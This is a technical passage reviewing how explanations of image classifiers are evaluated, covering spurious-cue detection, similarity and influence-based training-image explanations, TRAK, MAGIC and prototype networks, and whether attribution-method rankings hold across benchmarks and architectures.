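In the background experiment, the tester knew where to look. In practice, an engineer may receive a network that relies on a hospital's tag in X-rays and not suspect it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using attribution maps and rankings of training images. Their data were hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The networks were a small convolutional one and a ResNet-50.

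They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network $f$ relied on cue $c$ for class $j$, they added the cue to images that $f$ had put in other classes, and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x+c)\text{ predicts } j \,\big|\, f(x)\text{ does not predict } j\big)$$

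A network counted as spurious if this value was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The table shows the similarity of the attribution maps, measured by SSIM, for the tag on the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a key marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
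| Normal network on tagged images, and the same key | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps mark the tag when the network relies on it. But they also mark it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it. With the plain gradient on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps even matched the key better (0.76) than the spurious network's did (0.71). Someone who sees the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Gradient maps may highlight the tag's sharp edges in any network, and the key is blank almost everywhere, which may raise every score in the two upper rows.

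On untagged images, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks. The other three methods gave rather different maps, whose similarity Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. This difference is little help to the engineer, who has no normal copy of the network for comparison. Stripes gave similar results. With background blur, every attribution method performed poorly, even when the tester knew about the cue. Adebayo and colleagues note that an earlier study also found attribution maps ineffective for cues that are not plainly visible.

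The researchers ranked the training images by estimating how much giving each one more weight would change the network's error on a test image. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so they used a linear model trained to imitate the network. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. They then calculated the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the test image's class, and checked whether the distribution of this share differed between the spurious and the normal network.

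The distributions differed significantly only when the test image contained the cue, in which case more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. The ranking therefore helps only someone who already thinks of trying a tagged image, and even then the measure can give false confidence. All the tagged training images come from one class, so a network that relies on the tag may retrieve a consistent set of images from that class and look dependable. The 2020 study had reported a more hopeful result for the bird and dog backgrounds, where 91 per cent of the top-ranked images had a spurious background. But in a training set built that way, retrieving images of the right class would have done as well.

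Finally, 200people rated dog-breed networks on the same five-point scale as in 2020. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of the two groups that the network might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, top-ranked training images, TCAV results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

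| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the spurious network. With attribution maps, the median rating was 4 for the normal network and 3, a neutral rating, for the spurious one. With training images, the median was 3 in every condition, so people were more cautious about the spurious network than with predictions alone, but just as cautious about the normal one. The maps did slightly better in this comparison. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and willingness to recommend a network is only an indirect measure of whether someone has found the fault.

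*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. The disagreement does not affect the finding about blur, which is probably the most similar of the three cues to many natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can leave traces across the whole X-ray, so there is no particular place for an attribution map to highlight.

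## Testing explanations that show training images

Deletion and insertion curves require a ranking of the photograph's pixels, which an explanation made of training images does not provide. If a program explains the label "goldfinch" by showing five training images of yellow birds, a tester can't tell which pixels to delete from the photograph. The right test depends on why the program chose those five images. They may be the ones the network represents most similarly to the photograph, the ones that most affected the prediction, or prototypes that the network itself compares with the photograph.

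### Class and subclass tests for similar images

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, put 14 measures of similarity through three tests. Nine of the measures compare two images by their pixels, by the network's last hidden layer or by all its hidden layers together, using Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product. The other five use the gradient of the loss, the error that training reduces. For an image $z$, the gradient $g(z)$ contains one number per weight, showing how a small change to that weight would alter the loss on $z$. The gradient cosine

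$$\cos\big(g(z),g(z')\big)=\frac{g(z)\cdot g(z')}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(z')\rVert}$$

is high when two images would push the weights in the same direction during training.

The first test adapts the weight randomisation of Adebayo and colleagues. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training images by similarity to a test image, once with the trained network and once with a random one, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. Pixel measures failed with a correlation of exactly 1, because they ignore the network. Measures using all hidden layers also failed on the MNIST digits, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.80, but on CIFAR-10 their correlations were no higher than 0.13. A random network may respond mainly to the digit in an MNIST image, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about attribution maps, so the dataset may partly explain the failure on MNIST.

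In the identical class test, the most similar training image must belong to the class that the network predicts. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly divided the original classes into two groups and trained a network only to tell the groups apart. The most similar training image must come from the same original class as the test image. For example, a fire engine would be a poor explanation for a goldfinch even if both were in the same group. The researchers reason that people will ignore a classifier whose explanations look illogical, so both tests measure plausibility. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network and the larger MobileNetV2.

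| Measure | Class, small network | Class, MobileNetV2 | Subclass, small network | Subclass, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, pixels | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Influence function | 0.10 | not tested | 0.06 | not tested |
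| Gradient dot product | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

A training image chosen at random from the predicted class would be a useful control explanation. It would score 1.00 on the class test and about 0.20 on the subclass test when each group contains five original classes. Both dot products in the table did at most slightly better than this control on the subclass test.

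Averaged over image, text and tabular datasets, the gradient cosine succeeded in 99.6 per cent of class tests and 75.3 per cent of subclass tests. Hanawa and colleagues concluded that it was the only measure that met all the minimal requirements. The case for it is weaker on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where it picked the wrong subclass about half the time. The cosine over all hidden layers, which had failed only the randomisation test, did better there on both networks. Some of these errors may come from the networks, which did not have to separate the subclasses. Plots of their internal representations showed fairly clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10.

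### Why the gradient cosine passed

A dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so a training image with a very long gradient can score highest for almost any test image. Suppose the test image's gradient has length 1. A suitable goldfinch image with gradient length 1 and cosine 0.9 scores 0.9, but an unusual truck image with gradient length 20 and cosine 0.1 scores 2.0. Hanawa and colleagues found that the gradient dot product, the influence function and a related measure called the Fisher kernel kept selecting a few such images, whatever the test image showed.

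Dividing by the lengths removes this problem. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it raised the Fisher kernel's success rate in the class test from 0.20 to 0.93. The influence function improved only from 0.10 to 0.12, so its failure cannot be due to long gradients alone.

The gradient cosine has another advantage in the class test. For a linear classifier with a softmax, it splits into two factors:

$$\cos\big(g(z),g(z')\big)=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),\qquad r=p-e_y$$

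Here $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ is 1 for the image's label and 0 elsewhere. The label's entry in $r$ is therefore at most zero, and all the others are at least zero. If two images have the same label, every product of matching entries is at least zero, and so is $\cos(r,r')$. If their labels differ, the cosine can be negative. The measure thus uses the training image's label as an input, which makes it much easier to retrieve the right class. On CIFAR-10, the measure scored 1.00 even for a linear classifier that was 35 per cent accurate.

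The gradient cosine uses the class labels, so its near-perfect score on the class test is weak evidence that it reflects how the network works. Measures based on hidden layers do not use the labels. If one of them retrieves a warbler for a goldfinch, the network may represent the two birds alike, and the class test would then penalise the measure for correctly showing this. The subclass test is more informative about the gradient cosine, because the label factor alone did no better than chance on that test.

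### Estimating the effect of one training image

Influence has a definite right answer, the change in the prediction after removing a training image and training again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics to neural networks. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on image $z$ with weights $\theta$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained weights. For $n$ training images, removing $z$ changes the loss on a test image $x$ by approximately

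$$L(x,\theta_{-z})-L(x,\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

A positive value means that $z$ helped, since the loss rises without it. The formula comes from calculating how the best weights $\theta$ would shift if $z$ counted slightly less in training, then extending that shift linearly to the point where $z$ doesn't count.

The same approximation works well for an ordinary average. Take 100 numbers with a mean of 50, and let the loss for each number be half its squared distance from the estimate. Removing the value 149 changes the mean by $(50-149)/99=-1$, and the approximation gives $(50-149)/100=-0.99$. The total loss has a single minimum, and the mean lies at it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them.

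Koh and Liang repeatedly retrained a linear classifier of MNIST digits, leaving out one of the 500 images with the largest estimated influence each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then tried a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights. After removing an image, they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch. For the network's 100 most influential images, the linear correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

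They also showed that, for a network separating dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish showed dogs. An influential training image need not resemble the image being classified, so the influence function's poor result on the class test is not evidence that it estimates influence badly.

### Larger networks and the noise of retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, and continued training with each one left out in turn. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence. All the networks used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

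| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The good result on the small network did not carry over to ResNet-50. Training details also affected the correlations, but not in a consistent direction. For the highest-loss image, leaving out weight decay lowered the small network's correlation on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.35 but raised ResNet-18's on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69. Even with the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They also fell markedly when Basu and colleagues checked training images with unremarkable influence estimates instead of those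 with the top estimates.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the measured influence was itself unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training the network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million. The low ImageNet correlations therefore do not show how accurate the estimates were. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead.

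### What influence functions estimate

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the reason for this fragility still unclear and re-examined the validation procedures. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already proposed a detailed answer. They divided the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

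- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the existing weights.
- The calculation usually includes damping, a term that makes $H$ invertible but also keeps the weights close to their present values.
- If training stopped early, more training changes the network whether or not anyone removes an image.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
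- For large networks, software only approximates $H^{-1}$.

The straight-line and software errors were small in their experiments. Most of the mismatch came from the other three causes, which Bae and colleagues regard as differences in the question rather than mistakes in the estimate. They defined a quantity that matches the influence function's question better, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With $\theta^s$ for the present weights and $f$ for the network's outputs, it is the $\theta$ that minimises

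$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\big(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training images, the second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights near $\theta^s$. Together, they make the network unlearn one image while changing as little else as possible.

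Bae and colleagues removed 20 random MNIST images, one at a time, from the training sets of five networks. The rank correlation of the influence estimates was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, between −0.51 and 0.58 with continued training, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the three correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. Random images have smaller effects than the top-ranked ones that Basu and colleagues used, which may partly explain why the estimates agreed even less with retraining here.

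The two studies disagree on other points. Basu and colleagues found that continued training was a good substitute for training from scratch, but Bae and colleagues found that the difference between the two was one of the main sources of mismatch. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship between a network's depth and the size of the errors.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled images. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, agrees that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical reformulation of them. But an influence estimate that matches the PBRF doesn't show whether a new network, trained without a certain image of a yellow warbler, would still classify the test image as a goldfinch.

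### Removing many images at once

To test predictions about new networks, researchers now usually remove many images together. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An attribution method gives every training image $i$ a score $\tau_i$ for a particular test image. The tester draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, trains networks on each, and records their output $f(S_j)$ for the test image. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its images' scores, and the LDS is the rank correlation between actual and predicted outputs:

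$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big(f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)\big),\ \Big(\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\dots,\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big)\Big)$$

In an invented example, four training images A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −3 for the goldfinch. The predicted order of the six possible pairs, from highest to lowest, is AB, AC, BC, AD, BD, CD. If networks trained on those pairs give the order AB, BC, AC, AD, BD, CD, then AC and BC have changed places and the LDS is 0.94.

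Training the same network design twice on the same images can give different outputs, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. The expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ has a part that comes from this randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

No method that looks only at the training images can reduce the second term. Removing one image may change the output by much less than this random variation. Training on different halves of the training set produces larger differences. Suppose CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have independent effects of typical size $a$, some positive and some negative, and that the effects simply add up. Outputs for random halves then vary by about $\tfrac12\sqrt{50{,}000}\,a\approx112a$. Averaging five networks per subset, as Park and colleagues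 did, cuts the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. Under these assumptions, the ratio of effect to random variation is about 250 times larger than with one image removed and one retrained network.

Park and colleagues used 100 random halves, which required 500 networks per benchmark, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test images. They tested ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and on a two-class subset of it, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Influence functions did much worse than the best methods. Similarity between internal representations, the basis of nearest-neighbour explanations, also did not meaningfully predict how the output would change. A nearest neighbour may therefore show which images the network represents similarly, but it is a poor guide to which images caused the prediction.

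The most accurate earlier method, datamodels, obtains the scores by fitting them directly to the outputs of networks trained on random subsets. It may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of networks. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. It shortens each image's gradient by random projection to a list $\phi$, and computes

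$$\tau(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training images. The diagonal matrix $Q$ contains one minus the probability that the network gives each training image's correct label. If that probability is 0.99, the image's score shrinks to a hundredth, because removing an image that the network already classifies easily should change little. TRAK then averages over several networks and sets small scores to zero. It matched datamodels on the LDS at less than a hundredth of the computing cost on average. The comparison slightly favours TRAK, since its developers chose the cut-off for small scores by maximising the LDS on a set of trained networks.

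The LDS has limits as a test of explanations. It adds up scores over half the training set, whereas a viewer sees perhaps the top five images. It also assumes that effects add up, which fails if two near-identical goldfinch images can replace each other and only removing both matters. It compares rankings, so it does not show whether the predicted changes are the right size. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK's linear approximation distorts the values substantially but still separates highly influential images from unimportant ones, unless the random projection is too small. This is encouraging for explanations that show only the top images, but the proof covers networks with fewer weights than training images, and most image classifiers have far more.

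### Following one training run exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided the problem of random variation by changing the question. They fixed the initial weights and the order of the images, so that the output depends only on the training data, and asked how this particular network would have turned out with different data. If $w_i$ is the weight of training image $i$ in the loss, normally 1, their prediction is

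$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1)$$

MAGIC also computes the influence function, but it calculates the derivatives exactly, without $H$ or the assumptions behind $H$. It treats the whole training run as one calculation and works backwards through every step, adding up each image's effect on the final output.

When a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 was removed, MAGIC's LDS for a ResNet-9 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for two earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, the second of which approximates $H$ more carefully. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss almost exactly, whereas the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. Ilyas and Engstrom obtained a similar LDS, 0.97, for the language model Gemma-2B.

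The gap of 0.71 on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the test's design, because TRAK estimates the average behaviour of many networks and this test used a single one. Scores from the TRAK benchmark are not directly comparable with these, because that benchmark removed half the training set and averaged five networks. MAGIC's score falls as more training images are removed, because the straight-line prediction becomes less accurate, and it is visibly lower with 20 per cent removed.

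MAGIC also has to repeat its calculation for every test image, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. Each calculation took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10, so explaining 2,000 test images would take about three weeks. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single image, but explaining more images adds little time. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps is one way to achieve this, but it leaves out whatever the network learned from the images before that point. The only image classifier in the evaluation was a ResNet-9 on tiny photographs, so the result may not hold for ImageNet networks or vision transformers.

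### Whether prototypes keep their meaning

A ProtoPNet needs no test of whether its prototypes affect the prediction, because their match scores are used directly to compute the class scores. It does need a test of whether a match means what the displayed patches suggest. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed two ways in which it may not. In a deliberate attack, they added noise too faint for a person to notice, and a prototype showing a bird's head then matched the stomach of the bird in the test image. In a second experiment, JPEG compression, which is common in ordinary photographs and hardly alters how they look, changed the match scores substantially.

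Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned this concern into two scores. Both use bird photographs in which people have marked the positions of parts such as the beak and wings. Let $q_{jk}$ be the share of a class's images in which the best match for prototype $j$ covers part $k$. With $M$ prototypes and a threshold $\mu$,

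$$\text{consistency}=\frac1M\,\#\{j:\ \max_k q_{jk}\ge\mu\}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a prototype that covers the wing in 17 of 20 goldfinch pictures counts as consistent. The stability score is the share of cases in which a prototype still covers the same parts after the tester adds random noise to the picture.

These scores would detect a prototype that shifts from head to stomach. But like localisation scores, they can be high for a prototype that always matches the middle of the picture, and they do not show which property of the wing produces a match. Whether people find the matched patches similar has to be tested separately, using human judgements.

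More recent methods look for prototypes in networks that were not designed to have them. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, use an image generator to produce pictures for single channels of an ordinary classifier, without any training images. They measure a channel's purity, an idea adapted from an earlier method called EPIC. At the location where channel $c$ responds most strongly, purity is its response divided by the length of the whole list of responses there:

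$$\text{purity}=\frac{Z_c}{\lVert Z\rVert}$$

ProDG raises purity by rotating the coordinates used to describe the network's responses, then reverses the rotation in the final layer so that the class scores stay the same. If two channels have responses of 3 and 4, the purity of the stronger one is 4/5, or 0.8. Rotating the coordinates can turn the responses into 0 and 5, which raises the purity to 1. Any rotation reversed in this way leaves the predictions unchanged, so unchanged predictions cannot show that the chosen channels are the concepts the network uses, although Borycki and colleagues see them as a guarantee of faithfulness. Since ProDG optimises purity, a high value mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

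### Comparing examples with attribution maps

Weight randomisation and stability tests work for both attribution maps and explanations that show training images. The influence formula depends on the test image only through the gradient of the loss on that image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) derives from this that influence estimates for a simple network become more sensitive to small changes in the test image as the number of input values grows, much as attribution maps do.

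The resulting numbers are still hard to compare with those for heatmaps. If a slight change to the goldfinch photograph reorders only the top ten training images, the rank correlation over the whole training set stays close to 1, but a viewer who is shown the top five may see five new pictures. An equally small reordering of pixels would leave a heatmap looking the same.

Faithfulness scores can look even more alike while measuring different things. In the single-patch test by Hesse and colleagues, the best attribution map for an ordinary ResNet-50 had a rank correlation of 0.255. The earlier influence methods in Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC experiment reached 0.25. The first score measures how well a map predicts the effect of changing the photograph while the network stays the same. The second measures how well a method predicts the effect of changing the training set while the photograph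 stays the same. A map could predict the first effect perfectly and contain no information about the second. Unless people use both kinds of explanation for a common task, a tester can compare maps with each other, or sets of influential images with each other, but has no shared scale for deciding whether the map or the five yellow birds explain the goldfinch better.

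## Checking whether rankings hold across measures, networks and datasets

Someone choosing an attribution method for a hospital's X-ray classifier usually has to rely on a ranking obtained with ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Researchers have run several benchmarks to check whether such rankings hold when the measure, dataset or network changes. Some concluded that rankings mostly hold and others that they mostly do not, partly because their benchmarks compared different things and partly because a few methods cause much of the disagreement.

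### How to compare rankings

The tester starts by fixing a set of images and runs every method on them in each setting, meaning each combination of measure, network and dataset. Within a setting, the tester ranks the methods by their average scores, leaving out any method that cannot run in all the settings. With $K$ settings and $r_a$ for the ranking in setting $a$, the mean rank correlation over all pairs is

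$$\bar\rho=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho(r_a,r_b)$$

The correlation between two random orderings of $n$ methods averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.32 for 11 methods and 0.38 for eight. A correlation of 0.2 between two networks is therefore weak evidence that their rankings are related. The mean correlation over many pairs varies less. Eight networks form 28 pairs, so the mean for random orderings of 11 methods has a standard deviation of $0.32/\sqrt{28}$, or 0.06.

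An interval shows how much the result might change with a different sample. If the tester recalculates the correlation on random selections of the images, the interval shows how much it might change with other images but the same networks. Assessing whether the result would hold for a new network requires resampling the networks. Eight networks are a small sample for this, and their 28 pairs are not independent observations because each network appears in seven of them.

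### Measures of the same quality can disagree

According to Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) found that faithfulness scores depended heavily on the fill and the order of removal, and that the measures did not seem to capture a single property. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most pairs of measures had low rank correlations, but versions of the same measure with different fills agreed much better. On ImageNet, correlations between these versions ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and were at least 0.78 between constant-colour and blur fills.

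These correlations show whether a method scores well on the same images under different measures, averaged over the methods, not whether the measures rank the methods in the same order. Two measures could agree about the images but rank the methods differently, or the reverse. For example, Gevaert and colleagues found that the two removal orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, gave such closely related scores that calculating one would be enough. But when Duan, Li and colleagues ranked eight methods by each removal order in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), none of the nine correlations they calculated exceeded 0.8.

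Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), compared rankings of methods on a larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness and six for stability. The image part used ImageNet, retina scans and satellite photographs, with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and the vision transformer DeiT. For each method, they tested whether its ranks on the 11 faithfulness measures varied less than random ranks would. On average, a method's ranks did so in 44 per cent of the combinations of network and dataset. The ranks of Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, did so in every combination, and those of occlusion in none.

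Occlusion ranked third of 17 methods on the region perturbation measure and fifteenth on deletion. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to how the measures work. Region perturbation replaces patches of the image, as occlusion does to make its maps, while deletion removes much smaller groups of pixels. Measures that work in similar ways also tended to agree. Pixel-flipping, insertion and deletion gave similar rankings, but ROAD, which was designed to correct a fault in such tests, correlated negatively with them. Reporting deletion, insertion and pixel-flipping together therefore does not give a developer three independent confirmations.

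Even when measures agree about a method, they may do so because of how the benchmark ran it. LIME ranked in the bottom four of 17 methods on eight of LATEC's 11 faithfulness measures for images. But Klein and colleagues divided each image into about 200 patches and fitted LIME's linear model to only ten altered versions of it. Ten samples cannot determine 200 weights, so this result is weak evidence about how LIME performs with the hundreds or thousands of samples people normally use.

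### The dispute over what faithfulness measures specify

Klein and colleagues treat the 11 measures as imperfect approximations of one criterion. On this view, the way to handle disagreement is to use many measures, average the ranks and report how widely they vary. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two faithfulness measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, which supports a different reading, that measures disagree because they specify different criteria.

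Better measurement would not settle such a disagreement. To see why, suppose the network gives the goldfinch photograph a score of 0.90, map A marks the body and map B marks the head.

| Marked part | Score without it | Fall | Score with only this part | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body (map A) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Head (map B) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Removing the body lowers the score more than removing the head does, so map A is better if the test removes the marked part. Map B is better if the test keeps only the marked part, because the head alone nearly preserves the score. Both results are correct, since the body is more necessary to this prediction and the head is closer to being sufficient for it. Averaging the two rankings would produce a tie and hide both facts. Gevaert and colleagues also suggest necessity and sufficiency as candidates for the distinct properties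 behind the measures.

The choice between averaging and selecting matters most for methods in the middle of a ranking. DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on several reference images, ranked between first and sixth on nine of the 11 faithfulness measures in LATEC, so its high average is informative. A method that filters attention by relevance ranked first on three measures and last on one. Its average rank of 7.5 hides this spread, and whether a user adopted it would depend on the measure they chose. Some disagreements arise because measures have different purposes, but rankings also change with the choice of fill, the number of samples and noise, none of which corresponds to a different question about the network.

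### Changing the dataset or the convolutional network

Duan and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, ranks eight methods, mostly based on gradients, by how quickly accuracy changes as pixels are removed. It covers six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite scenes, dishes, ImageNet objects and places), but the detailed comparison used three of each. Correlations between rankings exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement, in 2 of 18 cases when only the network changed and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. With VGG-19, for instance, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but ranked third worst on the dishes. Using ROAD's method to fill in the removed pixels did not help in the four cases they tried.

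The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. Random orderings exceed 0.64 only about one time in twenty, so two rankings that correlate at 0.7 would fail the test even though they share much of their order. The counts show that a ranking on one network poorly predicts the exact order on another, but not that the two orders are unrelated.

Rankings changed little during training. For a ResNet-18 on the satellite scenes, the order after 200 passes through the data differed in only one respect from the order after 100 or 150. A team that continues to train the same network may not need to repeat the comparison. The result is weaker evidence about a network retrained from new random weights, because the checkpoints all came from one run.

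Duan and colleagues then combined all 26 cases into one leaderboard. If $P$ is the share of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$, the difference between their scores $\kappa$ should match

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to a 56 per cent chance that gradient × input would do better than Integrated Gradients on a new network.

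Gevaert and colleagues found that the ranking of two closely related methods reversed between datasets. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on one reference image, while DeepSHAP averages over several references, which takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most measures. On CIFAR-10 there was little difference, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. The networks also differed, from a small convolutional network for MNIST to a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

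Klein and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that rankings typically carry over between datasets and architectures. They base this on each method's rank averaged over all the measures of a given quality. When measures disagree, averaging moves every method's rank towards the middle and hides reversals that a single measure would show. Duan and colleagues looked at a single type of measure, so no reversals were averaged out. The two findings are compatible, but only the second applies to someone who plans to use one measure.

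In LATEC, the faithfulness ranks of 14 methods on images have a correlation of 0.72 between the convolutional networks and the transformer, calculated from the published average ranks. Expected Gradients comes first on both, but Grad-CAM falls from third on the convolutional networks to joint sixth on the transformer. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell of a feature map separately, falls from fourth to eleventh. Klein and colleagues name the Grad-CAM family and LRP as the two groups whose ranks depend most on the architecture.

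### From convolutional networks to transformers

Nishankar and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether rankings hold across networks. It runs the same 1,000 pictures through ResNet-50 and seven transformers. Two of the 13 methods, attention rollout and AttnLRP, run on only one of these networks, so the rankings were compared using the other 11. The mean rank correlation between networks was 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.00 ± 0.06 for shuffled rankings, so the rankings were related but far from identical. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with linear attention, the correlation was 0.17.

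The published pointing-game scores reproduce both figures and show a pattern that is not visible in the mean. The table groups the 28 pairs of networks by whether they include EfficientViT-B1 or B2, the two networks with linear attention.

| Pairs of networks | Number of pairs | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both EfficientViT | 1 | 0.67 |
| Neither EfficientViT | 15 | 0.63 |
| One of each | 12 | −0.02 |

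Rankings carried over fairly well among the other six networks, which include ResNet-50, but not at all from those six to the EfficientViTs. The overall mean of 0.35 therefore depends on how many networks of each kind the benchmark contains, and it would have been much higher without the EfficientViTs.

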